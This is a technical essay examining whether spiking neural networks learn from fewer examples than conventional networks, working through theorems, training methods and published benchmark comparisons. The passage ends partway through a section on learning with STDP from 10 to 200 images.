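Spiking neurons can reduce the number of units a network needs. In *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, Maass (1997) studied a task that amounts to checking two people's diaries for a day when both are free.

One spiking neuron can answer this if its connections have suitable delays. Each input for a free day sends one pulse, and all the pulses start at the same moment. Each pulse raises the neuron's voltage by 1 for one millisecond after it arrives, and the neuron's threshold is 1.5. The two connections for Monday have the same delay, as do the two for Tuesday, but the delays differ between days so that pulses for different days never overlap.

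| Day | Delay | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 ms | Anna free | nobody free |
| Tuesday | 2 ms | Ben free | both free |
| Wednesday | 4 ms | Anna free | nobody free |
| Highest voltage | | 1 | 2 |
| Does the neuron fire? | | no | yes |

The first case has more pulses, but they arrive one at a time.

A conventional on/off unit, which fires if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, can't do this even for two days. It would have to fire when both people are free only on Monday, and when both are free only on Tuesday. Each of those two pairs of weights must therefore reach the threshold, so all four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the unit must not fire when Anna is free only on Monday and Ben only on Tuesday, or the reverse, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold.

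Maass proved that a network of such units needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) of them for n days. For a year of 365 days, that is 43 units, while a network of 366, one for each day and one to combine them, is enough. In his proof, each of Ben's 2ⁿ possible diaries requires a different response to Anna's, and each unit can multiply the number of different responses by at most n + 1. Maass also proved lower bounds for units with smooth outputs, but these grow more slowly, as the square root or fourth root of n.

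The gap is wider for checking whether any two of n numbers are equal, when unequal numbers differ by at least 1. If each number sets the time of one pulse, equal numbers produce simultaneous pulses, which a single spiking neuron can detect. A conventional network with smooth units needs at least about n/2 units. Real neurons usually need more than two simultaneous pulses to fire, so Maass also analysed a version in which two groups of three pulses must coincide. For that version with 10,000 inputs, a common estimate for a biological neuron, the conventional network needs at least 1,663 units between input and output.

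Spiking neurons can also be worse than on/off units. If their pulses are simple blocks, as in the diary example, no SNN of any size can check whether two real numbers add up to a third, though three on/off units can. SNNs whose pulses rise gradually don't have this limitation.

### Why fewer units need not mean fewer examples

In the diary example, someone had already set the delays. A learner would have to find them.

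Suppose the inputs for ten days arrive in shuffled order, and the learner must work out which of the 20 unlabelled inputs belong to the same day. There are 654,729,075 ways to pair them up. Each training example comes with one yes-or-no answer, so 29 examples can produce at most 2²⁹, or about 537 million, different sets of answers. That is fewer than the number of pairings, so no learner can be certain of the right pairing with fewer than 30 examples.

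This calculation does not use the number of units. One spiking neuron that adjusts its delays has the same limit as a conventional network of 11 units that adjusts which inputs go to which unit, because adjusting either one selects from the same set of functions.

Compactness might still help indirectly. A network with few adjustable parts may be able to represent the right function and few others, which would leave fewer wrong functions to rule out. Whether this happens depends on how many functions a spiking neuron can represent, which Maass and his colleague Michael Schmitt worked out.

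### Spiking neurons and VC dimension

A delay can take infinitely many values, so counting functions doesn't work. Learning theorists instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a network can label in every possible way by changing its parameters.

A unit with one input that outputs 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other can label two points on a line in all four ways. It cannot label three points in the order 1, 0, 1, so its VC dimension is 2. The same kind of unit with n inputs has a VC dimension of n + 1.

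If a network could have fitted any labels on its training examples, fitting the true ones is no evidence that it will be right about the next example. The fit becomes evidence only when there are more examples than the network could fit whatever their labels. The largest number it can fit this way is called its VC dimension, and in the worst case, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

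Maass and Schmitt (1997), in *On the Complexity of Learning for a Spiking Neuron*, proved that the VC dimension of a spiking neuron with n adjustable delays grows in proportion to n log n, even if its weights never change. By their construction, a neuron with 1,024 inputs has a VC dimension of at least 4,320, compared with 1,025 for the on/off unit. The delays make the spiking neuron more versatile, so by this measure it needs about four times as many examples, or more.

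The theorem assumes a noise-free neuron with block-shaped pulses, and inputs that each fire at most once. It also concerns the worst case, so a spiking neuron might do much better on a task that suits it. But the theorem does not prove that spikes save data. Maass and Schmitt also showed that finding delays that fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even if each delay can only be 0 or 1. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

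Maass and Schmitt (1999), in *On the complexity of learning for spiking neurons with temporal coding*, report that a network of spiking neurons with k adjustable delays can compute a much richer class of functions than a network of on/off units with k adjustable weights. Fono and colleagues give a bound on the number of examples for an SNN with M connections and L layers, which grows as M × L × log(ML). The usual bounds for conventional networks also grow with the number of parameters times the number of layers, so these bounds show no obvious benefit from spikes.

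### A bound that hardly depends on depth

A newer theorem looks more favourable. Neuman, Dold and Petersen (2024), in *Stable Learning Using Spiking Neural Networks Equipped With Affine Encoders and Decoders*, studied SNNs in which every weight is positive and every neuron fires exactly once. A pulse makes the voltage rise steadily, at a rate equal to the connection's weight. The neuron then fires at time

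t = (θ + Σ wᵢ(tᵢ + dᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ

where θ is the threshold, and wᵢ, tᵢ and dᵢ are the weight, firing time and delay of each input whose pulse has arrived by then.

Apart from the term with θ, this is a weighted average of arrival times. If two inputs have weights of 1 and 3, and the first arrives 4 ms later than before but still in time to contribute, the output comes 1 ms later. A timing error therefore can't grow as it passes through the network, though it can shrink. Lengthening every delay by 1 ms in a ten-layer network moves the output by at most 10 ms. In a conventional network, each layer can amplify its input. If every layer doubles its input, a small change in the output of the first of ten layers is 512 times larger by the end.

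Because changes to the parameters have such limited effects, the network has fewer distinctly different functions to choose from. Neuman and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the average squared error on new data exceeds the error on the m training examples by at most

√(2(M·log(mK) + log(2/δ)) / m)

M is the number of parameters. The number of layers affects only K, which is inside a logarithm.

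Suppose, for example, that a network has 10,000 parameters, 50 inputs, one output between 0 and 1, weights between 0.5 and 2, and delays of up to 2, and that its error on new data must be within 0.1 of its training error with 95% probability. The formula gives a sample size of about 57 million for ten layers and 59 million for 100 layers with the same number of parameters.

Depth adds almost nothing to the number of examples required in theory, but 57 million is far more than such networks need in practice. Neuman and colleagues themselves report competitive results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with only 60,000 training images.

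They call the weak dependence on depth a "striking advantage" over conventional networks. That seems too strong, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the examples needed, and a smaller upper limit for spiking networks doesn't show that conventional networks need more examples. The result also depends heavily on the theorem's restrictions. Every weight must stay above some positive minimum and every delay below some maximum, and there can be no inhibition, by which one neuron makes another less likely to fire. Restrictions help conventional networks too. In 2018 Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir proved that, with suitable limits on the size of the weights, there are upper limits for conventional networks that don't grow with depth at all.

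Fono and colleagues mention another encouraging result, for neurons whose probability of firing depends on their voltage. The bound is tighter than those similar methods give for conventional networks, but this again compares one upper limit with another. They also say it is an open question whether sparse spiking could improve such bounds.

Proving that spikes save data would require finding a task that an SNN can learn from fewer examples than a conventional network needs. None of these theorems does that. A theorem could prove an advantage only over particular conventional designs or training methods, because a conventional network with feedback connections and on/off units can reproduce an SNN step by step.

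### Timing as a prior

A better argument for spikes is that spiking neurons have a built-in prior that suits some data. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, pulses that arrive together add up, while the effect of older pulses soon fades. This amounts to a prior that inputs close together in time are related. For example, a sound from the left reaches the left ear less than a millisecond before the right. If the connection from the left ear delays its signal by the same amount, the two signals reach the neuron together and make it fire.

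Imagine three vibration sensors on a machine. A certain fault makes them send pulses in a fixed order within 10 ms, and the task is to decide whether the fault occurred during a one-second recording, divided into 1,000 steps. Three learners might approach it as follows:

- A conventional unit that reads the whole recording at once has 3,000 weights. Examples of the fault early in the recording teach it nothing about the same fault later on.
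- A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, can slide a filter with 30 weights along the recording. It recognises the fault whenever it occurs.
- A spiking neuron with fixed weights and three delays of 0 to 9 ms has at most 1,000 possible settings, so its VC dimension is at most 9. It also recognises the fault at any time.

The spiking neuron has the least to learn. But most of its advantage over the first learner comes from using the same parameters at every moment, which the convolutional network also does. The rest comes from assuming that only the delays matter. An engineer could build that assumption into a conventional network by giving each sensor a single delayed connection. So the spiking neuron is a convenient way to get the right prior for this task, but not the only way.

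If timing saves data, it should help with locating sounds, recognising short spoken commands, detecting faults from vibrations, and reading gestures from event-based cameras. A saving seems less likely for photographs or tables, which have no timing until an engineer converts them into spikes. Text has an order but no natural timing, and a word may depend on one 50 words earlier. With a leak factor of 0.9, only 0.5% of a pulse remains after 50 steps, so an SNN would need some other form of memory to connect the two words.

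Animals do seem to use timing in this selective way. Maass's 2001 survey describes experiments on H1, a neuron in the blowfly that responds to moving patterns. When a pattern moved at constant speed, only the neuron's firing rate carried information about it. When the speed varied, as it does in nature, the timing of each spike carried several bits on average. Maass also argues that timing matters when a brain has to respond quickly. Some complex computations pass through at least ten stages in 150 ms, which leaves each neuron time for only one or two spikes, too few to convey a firing rate. None of this shows that spike timing lets an animal learn from fewer examples.

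### Are spikes what makes the brain sample-efficient?

Byrnes thinks engineers could copy the brain's high-level algorithms without copying its spikes. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, the useful part of the relation between its inputs and outputs can't be very complicated, however messy the biology is, so programmers could write ordinary code that does the same thing. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's example of artificial ears, which let people hear without simulating all the physics of a real ear.

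Byrnes even suggests that the brain's algorithms may be a poor fit for spiking neurons, and that evolution may have had to force them into that form because biology had nothing else to build with. He puts the chance that the first specialised chip for running human-level AI will use spikes at under 10%, though he says he has little basis for the number. One commenter replied that spiking hardware would eventually win because it uses less energy, but that is an argument about energy use rather than learning.

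Brains have good reasons to use spikes even if spikes don't help with learning. Spikes save energy if they are rare, as they are in the cortex. They can also carry signals much further than graded voltages, which fade within a few millimetres because nerve fibres are thin and leaky. A spike is an all-or-nothing pulse that the fibre regenerates along the way. The eye fits this second explanation well, because its light-sensitive cells pass graded voltages to their close neighbours, and spikes become dominant only in the cells whose fibres run to the brain. A computer chip can send a number from one side to the other without this fading problem.

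The main argument against Byrnes's view is that single neurons may do far more than the units in conventional networks. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained conventional networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from the cortex. To predict its spikes to the millisecond, they needed a network with five to eight layers. If each of the brain's neurons is equivalent to a deep network, leaving out the biological detail could leave out much of what the brain computes.

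However, the complexity they found doesn't come from spiking as such. When they removed one type of receptor, called NMDA, from the simulated cell, it still produced spikes, but a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it. These receptors act in the dendrites, the branching fibres that collect a neuron's inputs. A standard leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no dendrites, so ordinary SNNs lack the feature that made the real neuron hard to imitate. The experiment also measured how large a network it takes to represent a neuron. As with Maass's coincidence detector, we can infer little from this about how many examples a brain made of such neurons would need.

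The brain's evolved wiring could matter more than its spikes. SciTechDaily reports on a November 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner. They showed images to dozens of untrained networks of three conventional designs and compared the networks' activity with that of human and other primate brains viewing the same images. Adding more units made little difference to transformers (the design behind most language models) or fully connected networks, but it made convolutional networks much more brain-like, until they rivalled conventional systems trained on millions or billions of images.

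Bonner suggests that starting with the right design might "dramatically accelerate learning". That is plausible, since a convolutional network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat on the left of a picture looks like a cat on the right. But the study didn't test how many examples the networks needed to learn anything. It measured how closely their activity resembled the brain's, and showed that a network can resemble the visual brain, at least by this measure, without spikes or training.

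## Do spiking networks trained by gradient descent need less data?

No theorem shows that spiking reduces the number of training examples a network needs, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Most large SNNs were either trained by gradient descent, as conventional networks are, or converted from conventional networks trained that way. They are the easiest SNNs to test because when spiking and conventional networks learn in the same way from the same examples, any difference between their learning curves probably comes from the spikes.

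### Training through a spike

Gradient descent uses how much the error changes when a weight changes slightly. With a spiking neuron, the error usually doesn't change at all. For example, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1 might receive a pulse at each of two time steps through a connection of weight 0.5. Its voltage is 0.5 after the first pulse and 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 after the second, so it doesn't spike.

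Suppose the neuron should have fired at the second step. Raising the weight to 0.51 brings the voltage to 0.969, which is still too low to fire, so the error stays the same. The slope of the error is therefore zero, and gradient descent does not change the weight, even though the neuron came very close to firing.

Surrogate-gradient training keeps the real spikes while the network runs, and uses an invented slope only to calculate the weight changes. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, take theirs from the arctangent, a function whose graph looks like a smoothed step. A common version is

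slope of the spike ≈ 1 / (1 + π²(U − θ)²)

where U is the voltage and θ the threshold. The slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.29 when the voltage is 0.5 away from it, and 0.09 at a distance of 1. For the neuron above, training goes as follows:

1. Run the network through all the time steps with real spikes, and record every neuron's voltage at every step. Here the voltages are 0.5 and 0.95.
2. Compare the output with the correct one. The neuron gave 0 instead of 1, so the squared error is 1 and its slope with respect to the output is −2.
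3. Use the surrogate for the slope of the spike. The voltage was 0.05 below the threshold, which gives 0.98.
4. Go back through time to find how much the weight affected the final voltage. The second pulse contributed the full weight and the first contributed the 90% that had not leaked away, so the slope is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.
5. Multiply the slopes: −2 × 0.98 × 1.9 ≈ −3.7. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. The final voltage is now 1.3, and the neuron fires.

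The result differs from the true gradient, so some steps increase the error. A neuron whose voltage stays far from the threshold also gets very little gradient signal and may never recover.

The recording in the first step uses a lot of memory, because a network that runs for 12 time steps has to store 12 voltages for every neuron until the backward pass has used them. Memory and computation both grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *NeuronSpark* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking language model that uses up to 12 steps for every token.

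Even small SNNs can take a long time to train. *TP-Spikformer* (2026) reports that training one image network with 5.1 million parameters took 57 hours on a high-end GPU and used 77 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up about 20 megabytes, so nearly all of that memory held the network's activity on the 1,280 images it processed at a time. *Efficient Training of Spiking Neural Networks by Spike-aware Data Pruning* says that training SNNs often takes more computing resources than researchers with limited access to them can sustain.

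This extra computation matters for sample efficiency too, because repeated passes and ensembles save data by computing more. An SNN that takes 12 steps per token can make only about a twelfth as many passes over the text as a conventional network of the same size for the same amount of computation.

### Converting a trained network

Conversion avoids most of this overhead. An engineer keeps the conventional network's weights and sets each spiking neuron's threshold so that its spikes represent the original unit's output. With rate coding, the copy is approximate. Over ten time steps, a neuron can fire between 0 and 10 times, so an output of 0.37 becomes 0.3 or 0.4. More time steps make the copy more accurate but slower.

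Using the timing of spikes can make the copy exact. In the networks of Stanojevic, Woźniak and colleagues (2023), in *High-performance deep spiking neural networks with 0.3 spikes per neuron*, each neuron fires at most once, and an earlier spike means a larger number. Suppose a conventional unit receives 0.8 and 0.5 through weights of 1 and −0.4, so that its output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The spiking neuron calculates the same sum in two periods of one millisecond:

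- In the first period, the inputs arrive as spikes 0.8 ms and 0.5 ms before the end. After the first spike the voltage climbs at a rate of 1 per millisecond, and after the second at 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. By the end of the period it has reached 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.
- In the second period, the voltage climbs at a fixed rate of 1, whatever the inputs were. It reaches the threshold, also 1, after 0.4 ms. The neuron therefore fires 0.6 ms before the period ends, which the next layer treats as 0.6.

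If the sum is negative, the voltage doesn't reach the threshold in time, so the neuron doesn't fire. Not firing represents zero, which is what the conventional unit outputs for a negative sum.

Even if an SNN copies the original network exactly, the SNN's total training data includes the examples used to train the original network and any used to adjust the SNN afterwards.

### A spiking network that learns in exactly the same way

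Stanojevic and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2024) also trained networks of this kind directly, without surrogate gradients. Backpropagation can use the true slope because the time of a spike changes smoothly with the weights. In the example, raising the first weight from 1 to 1.1 moves the spike from 0.4 to 0.32 ms into the second period.

Earlier attempts had failed in deep networks. In one design, the rate at which the voltage crossed the threshold depended on the neuron's own weights, which distorted the error signal at every layer. In an eight-layer network with standard starting weights, this signal grew out of control as soon as training began. Better starting weights prevented this, but the network still drifted from the training path a conventional network would have taken.

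Fixing the rate at 1 removes the distortion. The spiking network then has the same weights as the conventional network, and each training example changes them by the same amount in both. *It's time to spike*, a summary for general readers, reports that the two sets of weights stayed aligned throughout training.

| Training images | Conventional accuracy | Spiking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.57% | 99.57% |
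| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.90% | 90.94% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 93.68% | 93.69% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 72.23% | 72.24% |
| Places365 (scenes, 365 classes) | 53.86% | 53.86% |

The small differences come from numerical errors and random variation between runs. A larger gap reported for 16-layer networks on MNIST, 99.42% for the spiking network and 98.43% for the non-spiking one, is probably a misprint, because the paper's text describes their performance as the same.

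For the last three datasets, both networks started from a conventional network that someone else had already trained. On Places365, Stanojevic and colleagues then used only 1% of the training images for further training. The SNN had already inherited an accuracy of 52.69% before that training began, so using 1% of the images does not amount to a hundredfold saving in data.

The two networks go through the same weights in the same order, so the spiking network needs as many examples as the conventional one to reach any given accuracy. An SNN could therefore save data only through some difference besides spiking, such as leaky voltages, adjustable delays or another learning rule. Stanojevic and colleagues' neurons have no leak, and each layer waits for the previous one to finish, so their design lacks the stronger response to inputs that arrive close together, which might have helped with sounds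 or movement.

### Accuracy on the same training sets

SNNs trained with surrogate gradients follow a different training path from conventional networks, so they could in principle learn more from each example and might therefore perform better after training on the same dataset.

On ImageNet, spiking networks trained by gradient descent score about as well as conventional networks. The 5.1-million-parameter network in *TP-Spikformer* classifies 73.9% of test images correctly. Two conventional networks of similar size, DeiT-Ti from 2021 and EfficientNet-B0 from 2019, reached 72.2% and 77.1%. A much larger spiking network, QKFormer, reached 85.65% in 2024 with 65 million parameters. A conventional network with about ten times as many parameters as QKFormer reached 87.8% in 2021 without training on images from outside ImageNet. All of these networks learned from the same 1.28 million photographs,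 and there is no sign that the spiking ones learned more from them.

Speech should suit SNNs better because its timing carries information. A standard test is the Heidelberg collection of spoken digits, which has about 8,000 training recordings in English and German, converted to spikes by a model of the inner ear. When Benjamin Cramer and colleagues introduced it in 2020, their best SNN scored 83% and a conventional convolutional network scored 92%. In 2023 Ilyass Hammouamri and colleagues reached 95% with an SNN that learned the delays on its connections as well as the weights. Later spiking results have been only slightly higher.

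The success of learned delays fits the idea that timing is a useful prior for sound. But it isn't good evidence that SNNs need less data than conventional networks, because researchers have spent years improving SNNs on this dataset, while the conventional score of 92% was only a baseline. The dataset also has no separate recordings for choosing a network's settings, and many researchers have used the test recordings instead, which inflates their scores.

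Equal accuracy on a full training set also doesn't mean two networks learned equally fast. Their learning curves might have crossed earlier, as those of Learners A and B do. To find out, researchers have to train both networks on several amounts of data.

Some SNN papers vary the amount of training data. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a billion-parameter spiking language model improved by 5.7% on question answering when its training text grew from 100 million to 500 million tokens. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), a model of the same size improved by 1.9% with the same increase. In *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025), a spiking network that decodes brain signals improved with more recording sessions in its pretraining data. These results show that SNNs benefit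 from more data, as other networks do, but they don't show which kind of network needs less, because they include no conventional network trained on the same amounts of data.

### A nearly matched comparison on text

Saunders and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison. They trained three kinds of language model on the same collection of educational web pages:

- a Transformer, the usual design;
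- RWKV, a conventional design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before;
- a version of RWKV whose units pass on spikes.

The difference between the last two shows how much spiking worsens performance. Saunders and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each kind of model. They then trained networks of several sizes with four compute budgets to find the lowest loss each kind could reach.

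| Operations used in training | Transformer | RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Cost of spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.34 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.441 | 0.26 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.256 | 0.23 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.062 | 0.23 |

The spiking model did worst at every budget. At the largest budget, its per-token perplexity was about 21, compared with 17 for ordinary RWKV and 14 for the Transformer.

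In the table above, the extra loss from spiking falls at first as computation grows, then stays at about 0.23. Saunders and colleagues conclude that it falls steadily, which would suggest that it might eventually disappear. For the two middle budgets, though, their comparison uses spiking losses of 3.482 and 3.296, which are higher than those of the best individual runs they list. The table uses the lower values they give elsewhere, which fit those runs. Four budgets are too few to predict what would happen in a much larger model.

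The experiment matches the designs on computation rather than tokens, but it still gives evidence about data. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens in all three designs, so networks of the same size read about the same amount of text at each budget. Ordinary RWKV trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ operations also beat the spiking version trained with 10¹⁹. The best spiking network at the larger budget had about 693 million parameters and read 2.4 billion tokens, compared with 349 million and 1.4 billion at the smaller budget. If the best ordinary RWKV split its computation between parameters and tokens in a similar way, it reached a lower loss than the spiking network with half the parameters and 40% less text.

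Saunders and colleagues also trained one larger spiking network, with 2.4 billion parameters, on 7.1 billion tokens. Training took 10²⁰ operations, and the network reached a loss of 2.76. The Transformer had reached a lower loss with a tenth of the computation.

The study is small, with only one run for each conventional network, so its exact figures could change. It also tests spikes on text, which has no natural timing, so it doesn't show whether spikes would help with speech or movement. But it is good evidence against the idea that a language model would learn from less text if its units exchanged spikes.

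Multiple-choice tests may miss this kind of disadvantage. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) built spiking versions of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. The spiking versions did about as well as the conventional ones on tests of understanding and common sense, but were clearly worse at predicting text.

### NeuronSpark's early lead

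Tang and colleagues make a more favourable claim for NeuronSpark, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on 2.1 billion tokens. In their trials, ordinary spiking neurons tended to fire at nearly every token or hardly ever, and training failed. They solved this by making the neurons' leak and threshold depend on each token.

NeuronSpark averaged 40.0% on eight multiple-choice tests, better than early versions of two conventional models, Pythia and Mamba, that had been trained on similar amounts of text. It also reached 95% of the score of the finished Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion tokens. On the face of it, NeuronSpark came close to the finished Pythia with less than a hundredth of the data.

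However, random guessing would earn most of that score, averaging about 34%, because five of the tests offer four answers and three offer two. NeuronSpark is 5.6 points above that level and the finished Pythia about 7.6 points, so NeuronSpark achieves 74% of Pythia's margin over guessing, compared with 95% of its raw score. Several of these tests are so hard for models of this size that even a large increase in training text adds only a few points, so the average is a poor measure of how much data a model has saved.

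The early versions of Pythia are also weak baselines. Pythia's training steps grew gradually over the first 3 billion tokens, so a copy saved at around 2 billion had not yet trained with full-sized steps. A fairer comparison would be with a conventional model of the same size whose whole training schedule was planned for 2.1 billion tokens of the same text. Even if NeuronSpark beat that model, spikes might not be the reason, because some of NeuronSpark's layers pass on voltages, which are real numbers, instead of spikes.

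### SpikingBrain and its inherited data

The best-known claim that a spiking model saves data comes from Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, a project led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They say their models matched many open conventional models with about 2% of the data that training from scratch usually requires. That figure is rounded up from 1.5%, which is 150 billion tokens divided by roughly 10 trillion.

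But SpikingBrain-7B started with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Pan and colleagues used their 150 billion tokens to adapt those weights to a form of attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer refer back to earlier words, that needs less computation. The finished model therefore depends on 18.15 trillion tokens, slightly more than the original. It also scores lower than the original on all five tests in the paper's comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scores 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

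Spikes also played no part in the learning that produced those scores. The headline results are for a version of the model that passed on ordinary real numbers throughout. Pan and colleagues added spikes afterwards by dividing each number by a threshold, rounding the result to a whole number, and writing it in binary with a spike for every 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 2.6 becomes 5, which is 101 in binary, so the neuron sends two spikes over three time steps.

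Setting this up for the 7-billion-parameter model took 128 sample texts and about an hour and a half on one GPU. Together with less precise weights, it lowered the average score on a group of tests from 70.0% to 68.8%. This could be useful for running a trained model on a low-power chip, but a conventional network would already have done the learning.

The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), used even less new data. It took only 14 billion tokens to adapt Qwen3-4B, which belongs to a family of models trained on 36 trillion. Replacing the model's attention layers initially raised its loss above 10, close to the 11.9 expected from guessing at random among Qwen's roughly 150,000 possible tokens. The model had temporarily lost nearly all its ability to predict text.

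The new model recovered quickly, scoring 69.9% on MMLU after 3 billion tokens of training, compared with 72.5% for the original. During that training, it also learned to imitate the original. A network starting from random weights would learn far less from 3 billion tokens, so nearly all of the new model's knowledge must have come from its inherited weights or from imitating the original.

Training a model to imitate another can make it harder to count the data it needed, even when it doesn't inherit the other model's weights. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) says that learning from a conventional teacher reduces the amount of data its spiking language model needs. That may be true of the spiking model's own training, but the teacher needed training data too. More text also still helped the spiking model, whose average accuracy rose by about 3% when its training grew from 10 billion to 25 billion tokens.

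| Spiking model | What it started with | New tokens | Tokens it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B's weights | 150 billion | over 18 trillion |
| SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B's weights, and the same model as teacher | 14 billion | over 36 trillion |
| BiSpikCLM-1.3B | a conventional teacher | 25 billion | 25 billion plus the teacher's |
| NeuronSpark-1.1B | random weights | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |

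For a developer who already has Qwen's weights, the smaller count is the relevant one, and 14 billion tokens is very little. But the reduction in training data doesn't depend on spikes. Engineers also convert Transformers to forms of attention that need less computation, without adding spikes, by reusing the original weights and doing a small amount of further training.

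## Do local learning rules need less data?

If SNNs trained by gradient descent need about as many examples as conventional networks, any saving in data is more likely to come from a different way of learning. The usual reason to expect a saving, given in *An Unsupervised STDP-based Spiking Neural Network Inspired By Biologically Plausible Learning Rules* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), is that backpropagation needs a lot of labelled data, while the brain learns quickly and without labels, using local learning rules. These rules, of which STDP is the best known, change a connection using only the signals available at that connection.

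### The STDP rule

In a review of spiking models, Rezghi Shirsavar, Vahabie and Dehaqani (2022), in *Models Developed for Spiking Neural Networks*, give the standard formula for STDP, which has two branches:

- if the sending neuron fires first, Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)
- if the receiving neuron fires first, Δw = −A × e^(−Δt/τ)

Δw is the change in the weight, Δt is the gap between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. A and τ can differ between the branches.

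Let A be 0.01, τ be 20 ms, and the connection's initial weight be 0.5. If the sending neuron fires 10 ms before the receiving one, the weight rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.006, to 0.506. If it fires 10 ms after, the weight falls by the same amount, to 0.494. With a 60 ms gap, the weight would change by only 0.0005.

STDP strengthens a neuron's connections from inputs that arrive just before it spikes, because those inputs probably helped cause the spike. When similar inputs keep coming, most of the neuron's weight shifts to the inputs that reliably fire early, so it responds sooner. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity* (Masquelier and Thorpe, 2007) uses this effect in a model of the visual system. After training on natural images, the model's neurons responded to patterns that were both prominent and common in those images.

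The formula contains no error term and no label, so STDP takes little compute to run, but something else has to keep the neurons from all learning the same pattern.

### How competition produces feature detectors

Most image networks prevent this with lateral inhibition, in which a neuron that fires suppresses its neighbours. They also tend to use a variant of STDP that acts only when the receiving neuron fires. This variant strengthens connections from inputs that were recently active and weakens those from inputs that were silent.

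In a toy example, two neurons, P and Q, receive input from a small image that shows a bar on either the left or the right. Each neuron fires if its weights from the lit pixels total at least 0.85. For simplicity, each update adds 0.2 to the total weight from the lit pixels and subtracts 0.2 from the total weight from the dark ones.

| | P: left, right | Q: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.0 |
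| After a left bar (P fires first and suppresses Q) | 1.3, 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| After a right bar (only Q fires) | 1.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 1.2 |

P now responds only to the left bar and Q only to the right. Without inhibition, both would have fired at the first left bar. Q's totals would have become 1.1 for the left bar and 0.8 for the right, so both neurons would detect the left bar and neither would detect the right.

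Dong and colleagues saw this happen in a small network trained with STDP alone, where many of the filters were copies of one another. Their full network classified 97.9% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, but only 28.26% without lateral inhibition. Competition evidently contributes a lot to what such networks learn, and conventional methods can use it too.

### Diehl and Cook's digit classifier

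The classic example is the network that Diehl and Cook (2015) trained on MNIST in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. Each of the 784 pixels in an image sends spikes at random times to every neuron in a single learning layer, and brighter pixels send them more often. When a neuron fires, it inhibits all the others and raises its own threshold for a while, so that the same few neurons don't respond to every image.

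After training, each neuron's weights look like a typical digit, such as a slanted 7 or a round 0. Diehl and Cook used labels only at this stage. They turned learning off, showed the network the training images again, and assigned each neuron to the digit that made it fire most. To classify a new image, the network averages the firing rates of the neurons assigned to each digit and picks the digit with the highest average.

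| Neurons | Presentations in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 82.9% |
| 400 | 180,000 (3 passes) | 87.0% |
| 1,600 | 420,000 (7 passes) | 91.9% |
| 6,400 | 900,000 (15 passes) | 95.0% |

Nothing here suggests rapid learning. The largest network went through all 60,000 digit images 15 times, and each presentation took at least half a second of simulated time, for a total of at least five days.

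Diehl and Cook list one saving, that the network could manage with few labels, but they didn't test how few. In the largest network, one image produces about 17 spikes, so a labelled image can help assign at most 17 neurons to a class. Assigning all 6,400 would take at least 376 labelled images, though the network could probably do without some of those neurons. Needing few labels could help a hospital that has thousands of scans but few diagnoses. But conventional networks can also pretrain on unlabelled data, and learning from few labels is different from learning from few examples.

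Spikes may also have little to do with the result. Diehl and Cook tried four versions of STDP and got similar accuracy from all of them. They compared their network to k-means, a standard method without spikes that groups examples and represents each group by its average. They said that with as many neurons as examples, the network would resemble nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new image the label of the stored images most like it. They therefore expected that adding neurons would raise accuracy to at most about 95–97%.

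### A test with 10 to 200 images

Dong and colleagues directly tested learning from small samples. Their network has a layer of 12 small filters that slide across the image, followed by a layer of 6,400 neurons, and STDP trains both layers. They compared it with a conventional network trained by backpropagation, which had the same structure plus a final layer for classification. Both networks learned from 10 to 200 randomly chosen MNIST images, with equal numbers of each digit.

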